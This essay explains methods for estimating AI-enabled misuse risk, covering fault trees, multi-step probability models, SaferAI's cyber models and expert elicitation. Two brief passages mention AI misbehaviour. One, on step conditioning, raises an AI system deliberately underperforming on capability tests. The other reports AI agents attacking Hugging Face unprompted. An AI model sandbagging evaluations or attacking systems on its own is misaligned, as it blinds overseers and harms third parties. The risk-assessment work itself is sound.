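Two kinds of diagram help to fill in the chain of events. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. Here is a simplified one for an imaginary attack:

- A town loses power for a week. This requires all of the following:
  - Someone decides to attack the power company.
  - The attacker gets into the control system, through any one of these:
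    - a stolen password
    - an employee who helps
    - a flaw in the software
  - Staff can't restore the power by hand.

An event tree starts with the first event and works forwards to its possible consequences:

- An attacker steals a password from the power company.
  - Staff notice and cancel it, so there is no harm.
  - Staff don't notice.
    - The password opens only the billing system, and the attacker steals customers' bank details.
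    - The password opens the control system, and the attacker cuts the power.
      - Staff restore it by hand within hours.
      - Staff can't restore it, and the town loses power for a week.

The event tree began with a password, so it leaves out two ways in that the fault tree includes, and the fault tree began with a power cut, so it leaves out the theft of bank details, which the event tree includes. An assessor who draws both is less likely to miss a path, though both trees can still omit one that nobody thought of.

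### Attacks with no precedent

Pruning scenarios by history tends to remove attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this bias might make them miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with AI worms (programs that spread by themselves). They think the bias may be justified over the next 12 months, because such new scenarios probably make up a fairly small part of the risk.

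That defence is reasonable for an estimate of yearly losses but weaker for catastrophes, because one unprecedented attack could do more harm than years of ordinary ones. Part of the example also happened within about a year, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Ignoring history causes the opposite problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised earlier assessments for focusing on unlikely worst cases and usually giving little or no weight to what was known about actual adversaries.

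An assessor should suspect a bias towards the past if every scenario on the list has a well-known precedent. To correct for this, the assessor can reserve some places for scenarios without a precedent, which a fault tree can help to find, and label them so that readers know which estimates aren't based on past cases. The assessor should also write down why each rejected combination seemed implausible. A combination rejected because "no hobbyist has the skill" should be reviewed when a more capable model comes out.

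### The pull of detail

Consider two predictions about next year:

1. An attacker cuts off power to a large city for a week.
2. In January, an engineer who has lost his job uses an AI agent to cut off power to a large city for a week.

Adding a motive and a method to a scenario can't make it more likely, since every case of the detailed scenario is also a case of the general one. The added details can still make it feel more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

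Suppose the first prediction has a 1% chance of coming true. If such an attack happens, suppose there is a 10% chance that it happens in January, a 20% chance that a January attacker is a dismissed engineer, and a 50% chance that such an engineer uses an AI agent. The second prediction then has a chance of 1% × 10% × 20% × 50%, or 0.01%. The details have made it a hundred times less likely. (All of these numbers are invented.)

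Assessors still need some detail, because it is hard to say how AI would help with an attack that nobody has described. But they may then treat the estimate for one scenario as the estimate for the whole risk. That estimate may be too high because the scenario is gripping, or too low because the assessor multiplies the probabilities correctly but forgets the other ways the city could lose power.

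Assessors can detect the problem by giving a short version of the scenario to some experts and a detailed version to others. If the detailed version gets higher estimates, the details are probably misleading people. To correct for this, assessors can first ask for the probability of the broad event, then ask what share of that probability the detailed scenario accounts for. They can also cut details that don't affect the outcome. Murray and colleagues do something similar when they leave out steps that an attack could succeed without.

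### Attackers who switch plans

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used a large event tree. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* describes the tree's stages, which include the attackers' choice of target and agent, the release, and the response. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities.

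DHS asked the National Research Council to review the work, and in 2008 the council's committee concluded that the work was not an adequate basis for decisions. Parnell and colleagues, five of the committee's members, object that the experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as if they were predicting earthquakes or reactor failures, even though terrorists look for weaknesses and choose whatever best serves their aims.

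They use the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. Beforehand, experts would have given a small probability to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center, and another small probability to it using planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small expected death toll, so the threat would have looked insignificant.

This argument is only partly right. The number would have been small because it was for one target and one weapon. A complete tree would also have included the alternatives, whose risks add up. But the experts could still have spread their probabilities too evenly and underrated the target Al-Qaeda had most reason to choose.

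Fixed probabilities are most misleading when someone uses them to judge a defence. Suppose terrorists have three possible routes, which would kill 1,000, 900 and 50 people, and experts consider each equally likely. The expected toll of an attack is 650. If the government blocks the deadliest route and the other probabilities stay the same, the toll falls to about 317, so the defence seems to halve the risk. If the attackers always take the deadliest route still open, the toll falls only from 1,000 to 900. (The numbers are again invented.)

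The committee wanted the attackers' choices to be a result of the analysis instead of something that experts put in. Parnell and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- A decision model treats the choices of terrorists and the government as decisions, and leaves probabilities for things that neither side controls.
- A three-level model has the government invest in defences, the attackers observe them and respond, and the government then limit the damage with what it has.
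- A game-theory model works out each side's best strategy against the other while allowing the consequences to vary at random.

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in its response to a draft of the review. It argued that the experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's models assumed attackers who always know which choice will do the most harm, when even the US government can't reliably predict that. A realistic model would need data on what the attackers *believe* will happen, and DHS pointed out that nobody has it.

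DHS and the National Academies committee are closer than this exchange suggests. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, calls event trees insufficient when analysts use them *alone*. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, a reply to the committee members, defends event trees but also counts decision trees as useful. Attackers do make mistakes, as DHS argues, so a model in which they always choose perfectly is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But their choices also change when the defences do, as the committee argues, and a fixed probability can't reflect that.

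The same problem arises with safeguards on AI. If one developer's model refuses to help, an attacker can try a rival's model or one whose weights are public. Some will instead give up or settle for a less harmful attack. An estimate probably leaves out these responses if it removes all the risk from the blocked route and doesn't change the risk from any other. Assessors can correct this by asking experts what attackers would do next and then estimating all the scenarios again.

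If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more people may also try it. Murray and colleagues expect this, but their models don't yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success.

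## Breaking a scenario into steps and putting numbers on them

A scenario that names an attacker, a target and a harm still doesn't give anyone a probability. To get one, Murray and colleagues multiply four estimates:

*Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Assessors count actors separately from attempts because AI might lead more people to attack and also let each of them attack more often. The probability of success usually takes the most work to estimate, so assessors split it into steps.

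### A worked example

Imagine an attack with four steps, all of which must succeed. Every number in the table is invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Step 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.0005 | 0.0024 | 4.8 |
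| Successes per year | 0.005 | 0.036 | 7.2 |

Without AI, the 20 actors make ten attempts a year between them and one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, so a success comes about once every 200 years. With AI, they make 15 attempts a year and roughly one in 400 succeeds, so a success comes about once every 28 years. If each success killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 50 a year to 360. That figure is an average over many years. Most years would have no deaths and about one in 28 would have 10,000, so anyone worried about catastrophes needs to know the rate of successes as well as the expected deaths.

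The sevenfold rise is 1.5 × 1.2 × 2 × 2. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides the credit for a rise like this using logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. By this method, steps 2 and 3 each account for about 35% of the rise, the extra actors for 21% and step 1 for 9%. A researcher who tested AI only on step 1 would have found a 20% improvement and missed most of the change.

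AI left step 4 unchanged, so even if it made the first three steps certain, only one attempt in 20 would succeed. Anterola and colleagues make a similar argument about biology, where some stages mainly need information and others need materials or hands-on skill. They write that large gains in the first kind may not raise the overall chance of success much while the second kind stays very hard.

That is true of the level of risk but not of the proportional rise, because doubling the chance of step 2 doubles the result however hard step 4 is. A hard final step is reassuring if the earlier steps were already easy, because then AI has little left to improve. In the example, the earlier steps together had only a 1% chance, so the risk could rise a hundredfold with step 4 still at 0.05. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are eroding the physical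 barriers, so they treat the reassurance as temporary.

The formula can account for safeguards with a multiplier for access, like the one Anterola and colleagues use. The multiplier should apply only to the risk that AI adds, because attackers who can't get AI can still attack without it. Suppose safeguards keep AI from half the actors in the example, and the newcomers among them give up. The rate then falls to 0.0205 successes a year, halfway between the rate with AI (0.036) and the rate without it (0.005). Halving the whole with-AI rate would instead give 0.018, and the same method would give a rate of zero under perfect safeguards, even though some of the risk existed before AI.

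### When any one route will do

Attackers often have several ways past an obstacle. In the earlier fault tree for a power cut, they could get into the control system with a stolen password, a helpful employee or a flaw in the software. Suppose these work with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the attackers can try all three. They stay out only if every route fails, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.5. So they get in about half the time. Engineers call this an OR gate, and they call a set of steps that must all succeed an AND gate.

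Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one route rules out the others. In their example, data thieves can send files out over the network or have an insider carry them out on a USB stick, but won't do both because of the risk of exposure. If the power company's attackers could try only one route, their chance of success would be 0.3 if they picked the password and 0.2 if they picked at random.

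Choosing the wrong gate can cause a larger error than a bad estimate. An assessor who treated the three routes as steps that must all succeed would get 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, which is more than 80 times too low. Anterola and colleagues think this mistake is a danger in biology, where attackers may have several ways to obtain material or to deliver it. Giving each stage one small probability understates the chance of success if the routes can replace each other. Experts still disagree about whether they can.

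An assessor can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give attackers a 65% chance of getting through, but only if the routes succeed or fail independently. If one alert security team would stop all ten, the chance is close to 10%, and adding more routes to the list would hardly change it.

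### Attackers who pass one step tend to pass the next

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional, which means that the estimate for step 3 is for attackers who have already passed steps 1 and 2. In symbols, for three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This is an exact rule of probability, and it holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. People get wrong answers when they estimate the probability of a step without assuming that the earlier steps have already happened.

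Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 probability of passing each of four steps. The rest are unskilled and have a 0.1 probability of passing each step. The skilled attackers complete all four steps 66% of the time, and they are a tenth of the total, so the true overall success rate is 6.6%. Across all attackers, the average chance of passing any one step is 0.18. An assessor who raises this average to the fourth power gets 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 60.

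The two answers differ because each step filters out unskilled attackers:

| Step | Share of attackers reaching it who are skilled | Their average chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.89 |

Multiplying the last column gives 6.6%, as it should.

Few people would guess 0.89 for step 4 after starting at 0.18. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, puts conditional probabilities first in a list of advice that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, but he thinks knowing the rule isn't enough. A passage of his in *The multiple stage fallacy* suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine an early success than when they see one. An expert told to "assume the attackers have passed steps 1 to 3" may still picture ordinary attackers who got lucky, when the better inference is that these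 attackers are skilled.

A simple remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. Anterola and colleagues propose this for biology, where a team that manages one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. Their cyber model doesn't do this, and they acknowledge that it neglects the connection between stages. SaferAI's scenarios partly do, because each covers a single level of attacker, but some gangs within a level are still better than others.

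SaferAI's team also asked experts to judge each step given success at the previous step, rather than at every earlier step. These conditions are equivalent if attackers can reach a step only by passing everything before it, and if the expert keeps that in mind. In this example, an expert who considered only the previous step would give 0.5 for each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and the result would be 2.25%, about a third of the true rate.

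The mix of attackers also matters when AI changes their number. Suppose 20 attackers, two of them skilled, try once each, and AI then attracts ten more who are unskilled, without improving their skills. Multiplying the new total by the old average success rate would suggest that the risk rises by 50%. It actually rises by about 0.1%, because the newcomers almost never succeed. If AI also made the unskilled attackers competent, the risk could rise by far more than 50%. An estimate of how many attackers AI adds is therefore of little use without an estimate of how skilled they are.

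Analysts often represent such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it influences, and probabilities attached. To represent skill, an analyst adds it to the diagram and draws an arrow from it to every step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes these networks as a basis for setting risk thresholds, and SaferAI's models also use them.

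If evaluators fail to draw out what an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately performs badly on tests, every estimate based on those tests will be too low, across a whole set of risk models. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other input if their models included it.

### Long chains and missing routes

Even someone who conditions correctly can make a probability too low by adding steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding, yet 80% sounds generous for any one of them. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Yudkowsky's explanation, which is that people avoid probabilities that sound overconfident. Their estimates drift towards the middle, and multiplying enough middling estimates together gives a number close to zero. His main example is Donald Trump's nomination in 2016. In late March, prediction markets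 put Trump's chance at about 75%, which would fit an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. According to the article, the 90% might have sounded reckless without the markets.

An estimate of 90% success at each step of a long attack can be too low. Anterola and colleagues report that in a recent test, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten runs. A 90% chance at each step would have given it a 3% chance of finishing. To finish 60% of the time, it needed an average of more than 98% per step. The test was only ten runs on a practice network, so it doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against real companies.

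Yudkowsky points out that long chains also tend to leave out other ways to reach the same goal. Engineers can allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that an attack succeeds by a route not in the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero. They describe this as a simplification for a first attempt and don't claim to have included every path.

Setting the leak to zero understates the total risk but can overstate how much AI multiplies it. Suppose unmodelled routes add 0.001 to each attempt's chance of success in the worked example, with or without AI. The rate then rises from 0.005 to 0.015 successes a year without AI and from 0.036 to 0.051 with it, so AI multiplies the risk by 3.4 instead of 7.2. If AI mainly helps attackers find new routes, however, the original multiplier is too low.

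A leak is hard to estimate because it covers routes nobody thought of. For common crimes, an assessor can count how many past attacks took a route that the model lacks. There is no such record for mass-casualty biological attacks, so any figure would be a guess, including zero, which is unlikely to be right. Showing the result for a few different leak values at least lets readers see how much it depends on the leak.

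### From single numbers to ranges

An expert who gives 0.1 for a step may consider anything from 0.05 to 0.2 plausible, and the estimate of the total has to reflect that uncertainty. If each of the four steps in the worked example without AI is equally likely to have half or twice the probability in the table, there are 16 possible combinations. The rate is 0.0003 successes a year if every step takes its lower value, and 0.08 if every step takes its higher value. The highest rate is 256 times the lowest, although the probability of each step varies only by a factor of 4.

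The average of the 16 results is 0.012 a year, more than twice the 0.005 in the table. The average is higher because doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. Multiplying everyone's best guesses can therefore understate expected harm even when each guess is sensible.

Real models have too many combinations to list, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats the process many times. The share of results above a given amount is the estimated probability that the true figure exceeds that amount.

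To run one, analysts have to turn each expert's range into a curve that gives some values more weight than others. For quantities such as attempts per actor, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. With an invented best guess of 0.5 attempts a year and limits of 0.1 and 3, the average is 0.85, which is well above the best guess because the upper limit is much further from it than the lower limit is.

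Each run of their simulation takes all its values from a single expert. In a two-step model, a pessimist might give each step a 0.9 chance of success and an optimist might give each 0.1. Keeping each expert's answers together produces 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the experts at each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which relies on step probabilities that neither expert gave.

A quicker check is to change one or two steps and see how far the total moves. Anterola and colleagues did this for attacks on company networks. They varied the probability of one step between 0.50 and 0.80 and another between 0.70 and 0.95, and the chance of completing the chain moved from about 0.05 to 0.12. Ratios are sometimes more stable than totals. If the figure for step 4 in the worked example is wrong by the same factor with and without AI, the error changes both rates but not the sevenfold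 rise between them.

Simulation can't add possibilities that the experts left out of their ranges. This matters most for harm per successful attack, because a few enormous attacks may do most of the damage. Suppose 999 successful attacks out of 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate the risk in such cases, so they recommend modelling the extremes separately.

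Past damage is little guide to those extremes. To count as catastrophic, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, which summarizes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025, SaferAI and its collaborators published models of the nine cyber scenarios described earlier. SaferAI's post introducing the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, presents the models as a first attempt and compares them with WASH-1400, the 1975 study that first applied probabilistic methods systematically to nuclear reactor safety.

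All nine models use the four-part formula. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims attackers may have during an intrusion, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. Some preparation can't really fail, so the team gave it a probability of 100% and let better preparation raise the chances that later steps succeed.

Each model estimates the risk from attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The October 2025 AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the models. The largest proportional rise was for email fraud by hobbyists, because AI can write personalised messages and collect information about victims. With the hypothetical AI, the estimated risk was significantly higher again.

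None of the four factors consistently drove the increases. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any model, partly because more attempts raise the risk of being caught.

The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the October 2025 AI lowered the estimated risk. This was partly because the estimators expected AI tools to mislead attackers or slow them down. It was also a quirk of the method, since the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than the team had used for attacks without it, which pulled down the averages.

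The formula for averages shows how this can happen. Suppose attempts per actor without AI have the best guess of 0.5 and limits of 0.1 and 3 used above, which give an average of 0.85. For attacks with AI, an estimator raises the best guess to 0.6 but sets limits of 0.4 and 0.8, which give an average of 0.6. The best guess rises by 20%, but the average falls by 29%. The team found the same effect on single factors in other models, where increases in other factors usually outweighed it. The count of seven out of nine is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the estimated increases for some of the seven may be too small.

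A language model playing five different cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects in eight of the nine models. A panel of human experts supplied the estimates for the ninth, which covered ransomware against small companies. The language model also assessed that scenario, and the human estimates of the increase in risk were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of actors. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so three factors that are each 70% lower make the total 37 times lower.

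The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That advice is sound, though the human panel's results suggest that even the comparisons could change if people replaced the simulated experts. The models also have errors in both directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out. They overstate the risk by assuming that attackers get past all safeguards and that defenders don't respond. They also understate it by leaving out some attack routes and probably by underestimating extreme losses.

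The "best AI" in the models is also out of date. It solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, but Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% by July 2026. Current systems are closer on that test to the hypothetical AI than to the October 2025 one.

### How finely to split

Murray and colleagues give several arguments for splitting a scenario into small steps. Experts find a narrow question easier because they don't have to consider several factors at once. Small steps also match the narrow skills that AI tests measure, and they show where a defence should be targeted. If two experts disagree about the total, comparing their estimates for each step shows where they differ.

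Splitting a question into steps also has practical drawbacks. An expert who answers a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a certain kind of network, can draw on how often such hackers have succeeded, whatever methods they used. When the question is split, the assessor has to name the methods and will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks when they judge the separate steps, so that the combined answer describes an attack nobody had in mind. Every step also takes time. The ransomware model for small companies has ten factors, each judged at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

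Small errors in the same direction also compound. If experts put the probability of every step 20% below its true value, a four-step model gives 41% of the true overall probability and a 14-step model gives about 4%. Random errors partly cancel, but the reluctance to give high probabilities consistently lowers the estimate. Double counting also lowers it, as when an assessor allows for the chance of detection within each step and then adds a separate "avoid detection" step.

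Some critics would break scenarios into far fewer steps. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling, especially if the experts know more about an AI system than its test scores. SaferAI conceded in reply that relying on two tests was probably the main limitation of its approach. Some of its experts had objected that the test task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

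GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, took the direct approach and asked experts what would happen if a particular AI capability became widely available. The median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damages rose two- to fivefold. Such answers can account for routes that nobody listed and for links between steps. But a tripling doesn't show which obstacle AI would remove, so it is less useful to defenders. GovAI also stresses that the sample was small.

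How finely to split a scenario depends on what evidence is available. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and they leave a step whole if there are data on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they do it. It also makes sense to separate steps that AI affects differently, such as writing a message and handling equipment, and to merge steps it affects in the same way. If testers can run a whole chain, as in the 32-step network attack, their result is better evidence about that chain than separate estimates of each step.

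It takes little extra effort to ask experts for the total both ways, step by step and as a whole. If the steps multiply to 0.1% but the same experts put the whole attack at 5%, they may have forgotten a route or failed to condition on earlier successes, or a vivid story may have inflated their estimate of the whole. Going back through the steps should show which. Assessors can also check their estimate of the risk without AI against history. If 50 years have passed without an attack, the worked example's 0.005 successes a year is plausible, but at 0.5 a year, at least one of the inputs is almost certainly too high.

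## Asking experts for probabilities

Many of the numbers in a risk model can't be estimated from records of past cases, so assessors have to get them from experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this, but it is slow and expensive. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that expert judgement is prone to mental biases and usually needs an experienced facilitator. Emailing five specialists for a number is cheaper, but each will probably interpret the question slightly differently.

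### Whom to invite

A panel on misuse needs people who know the technical steps of an attack and people who study attackers, because few people are expert in both subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this problem when it assembled 46 experts to judge the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

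The institute also invited 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They know less about the subject but have more practice with probabilities. Parry and colleagues found that such generalists also predicted the result of one laboratory trial of AI assistance better than biosecurity and virology experts did.

Most invited experts decline to take part. SaferAI's team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware panel, and nine accepted. For their survey of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 completed it. Roughly 40% of their final panel of 272 came through other channels, including a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts are. An assessor can check for this bias by asking those who decline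 for a single quick estimate and comparing their answers with the panel's.

### From the briefing to the final answers

Before asking for numbers, the facilitator sends everyone the same briefing, with the exact question, the assumptions about AI systems and safeguards, and any relevant data. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to start from. Even with data, they can go wrong. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure supplied for attacks without it. The team suspects that this expert ignored the supplied figure, but the expert may have thought that AI would hinder attackers at that point. A facilitator who spots such an answer can ask the expert to explain it.

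Next, the experts answer practice questions whose answers the facilitator knows and they don't, such as how many ransomware complaints the police in some country received last year. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the right answer 80% of the time. If only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the right answer, the expert learns to give wider ones. Most people start out overconfident in this way.

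Then each expert answers the real questions alone, so that nobody copies the most senior person in the room. A common format comes from the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It has four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

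Asking for the limits first makes it harder for experts to settle on one number and add a little on each side. The fourth question lets them choose a range they can defend instead of making them guess a fixed one, such as a 90% range. SaferAI's team used the format partly because of evidence that it reduces biases in experts' confidence.

The ranges that result aren't directly comparable. Suppose one expert thinks a gang attempts 0.5 attacks a year, with limits of 0.1 and 3 and 80% confidence. A colleague also says 0.5, but with limits of 0.3 and 1 and only 50% confidence. One simple remedy is to stretch the colleague's range until it represents 80% confidence too, by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50. The limits become 0.18 and 1.3. The colleague is still more certain than the first expert, but much less so than the original range suggested. (These numbers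 are invented.)

After the first answers, the experts see each other's estimates and reasons. SaferAI's team held an online workshop, led by superforecasters, to discuss the disagreements. Saeri and colleagues ran an entirely written Delphi study, in which experts exchange answers and reasons over several rounds. In the second and third rounds, participants saw unsigned comments and charts of everyone's answers. Anonymity keeps people's status from influencing the discussion, but talking live makes it easier to notice that two people have read a question differently.

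Discussing biological risks can itself be dangerous, because an expert who explains why an attack would work may give somebody the idea. For this reason, the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of its main discussions. They collected those forecasts in separate surveys, without asking for written reasons. This is safer, but it means nobody can check the reasoning behind the forecasts.

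Finally, everyone answers again in private. The answers usually move closer together, which may mean people have learned something or have deferred to the majority. Their written reasons help distinguish the two. An expert who moves from 5% to 1% after hearing about a laboratory obstacle has learned something, while one who moves because "most of the group said 1%" has added no information. Experts who still disagree should keep their own numbers.

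### Scoring the experts first

The protocol ends by combining the experts' estimates, and SaferAI's team weighted its experts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

For every such question, each expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall in the lowest interval about once, in each of the middle two about nine times, and in the highest about once. Cooke's calibration score measures how easily chance alone could explain an expert's departure from this pattern. If the truth falls in the highest interval eight times out of 20, the expert has clearly been guessing too low.

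An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, however eminent they are.

Testing experts on questions with known answers works best when those questions resemble the real ones. Ransomware gangs attack often enough to provide statistics for many such questions. An assessor of biological attacks could ask how often laboratories fail at some routine procedure, but has no comparable data on how often terrorists succeed in causing a pandemic. An expert who answers the laboratory question well may have no special knowledge of terrorists' chances.

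### Biologists and superforecasters on epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked for the same probability under each of 13 assumptions about how well AI would perform in early 2026. The median expert answered 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Several other capabilities raised the estimate about as much. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

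The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects more than better troubleshooting. An expert who imagines AI beating virologists by early 2026 also imagines faster AI progress in general, and may raise the estimate for that reason too. Isolating the effect of troubleshooting skill requires asking the panel to hold everything else fixed.

The panel was more optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus, safeguards lowered the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. But these safeguards included keeping the weights of developers' most advanced models private, along with protections against jailbreaking and screening of DNA orders. The 0.4% estimate therefore doesn't apply if anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

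Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But AI passed the troubleshooting test by April 2025, before even the early date the panel had been told to imagine. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Predicting AI progress and judging what a terrorist could do with AI take different knowledge, so this mistake doesn't automatically discredit the risk estimates. It is a reason to ask about the two separately, as the institute did. A reader who trusts the biologists about laboratories but not about AI can keep their conditional risk estimates and get forecasts of AI progress from someone else.

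Conditional answers can also reveal inconsistent estimates. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 0.3%, the risk if AI reaches some capability in time at 1.5%, and the chance that it does at 60%. The overall risk should then be at least 60% of 1.5%, or 0.9%, so the expert has to change one of the three answers. A facilitator can point this out during the discussion.

### Nine cyber experts

SaferAI's panel judged one attack in detail, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking tests. For each task, they estimated every part of the risk model, assuming the attackers' AI could solve tasks up to that difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had piloted the idea with one of the tests. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps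 that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time without AI. The work still took the experts weeks or months.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* examines whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. Someone who estimates 50 attacks a year when everyone else estimates about 10 has reason to give a wide range, unless that person knows something the others don't. For each expert, the paper calculates the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert was always least certain where the disagreement was greatest, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

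Equally wide ranges from two of these experts may therefore mean different things. The correlation doesn't show which expert was right, because it compares each person with the group rather than with the truth. All nine could be wrong, and the person with the lowest score could be the best informed. Practice questions with known answers would give a better indication.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. The team notes that this could simply be because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1. Whatever the cause, an assessor with only a few hours of experts' time should probably spend most of it on the quantities, where answers can differ by the largest factors.

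### AI models as simulated experts

Nine models with several factors each, at several levels of AI ability, need thousands of estimates. Few panels would agree to supply them, so SaferAI's team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. Before giving a number, Claude had to break the test task into steps, judge their difficulty and work through what an attacker could do with that level of skill. The team dropped a second round, in which the simulated experts saw the combined answers, because it barely changed the quality of the estimates in early trials.

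For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' much lower estimates of the added risk therefore came mainly from their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did. That isn't strong evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model with different instructions. If the model underestimates the number of ransomware gangs, it will probably do so in every role. Five simulated experts who agree should count for much less than five people who reached the same answer from separate experience.

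Some of the simulated experts' answers were also inconsistent. An AI system that can solve a harder task and all the easier ones should help attackers at least as much as one that can solve only the easier ones, but the simulated experts sometimes gave the more capable system a lower estimate. The human experts did this less often, but they saw all the task descriptions together, which may have prompted them to order their estimates by task difficulty. The team also suggests that the model simulating the experts may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than the team did when ranking them.

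Murray and colleagues describe four checks on the method, including whether the estimates track the difficulty of the tasks and whether they change sensibly when the attacker becomes more capable or the target better defended. These checks can catch nonsensical estimates, but they can't establish that the estimates are accurate. Comparing them with human experts' estimates can't establish that either, because nobody knows how accurate the experts are.

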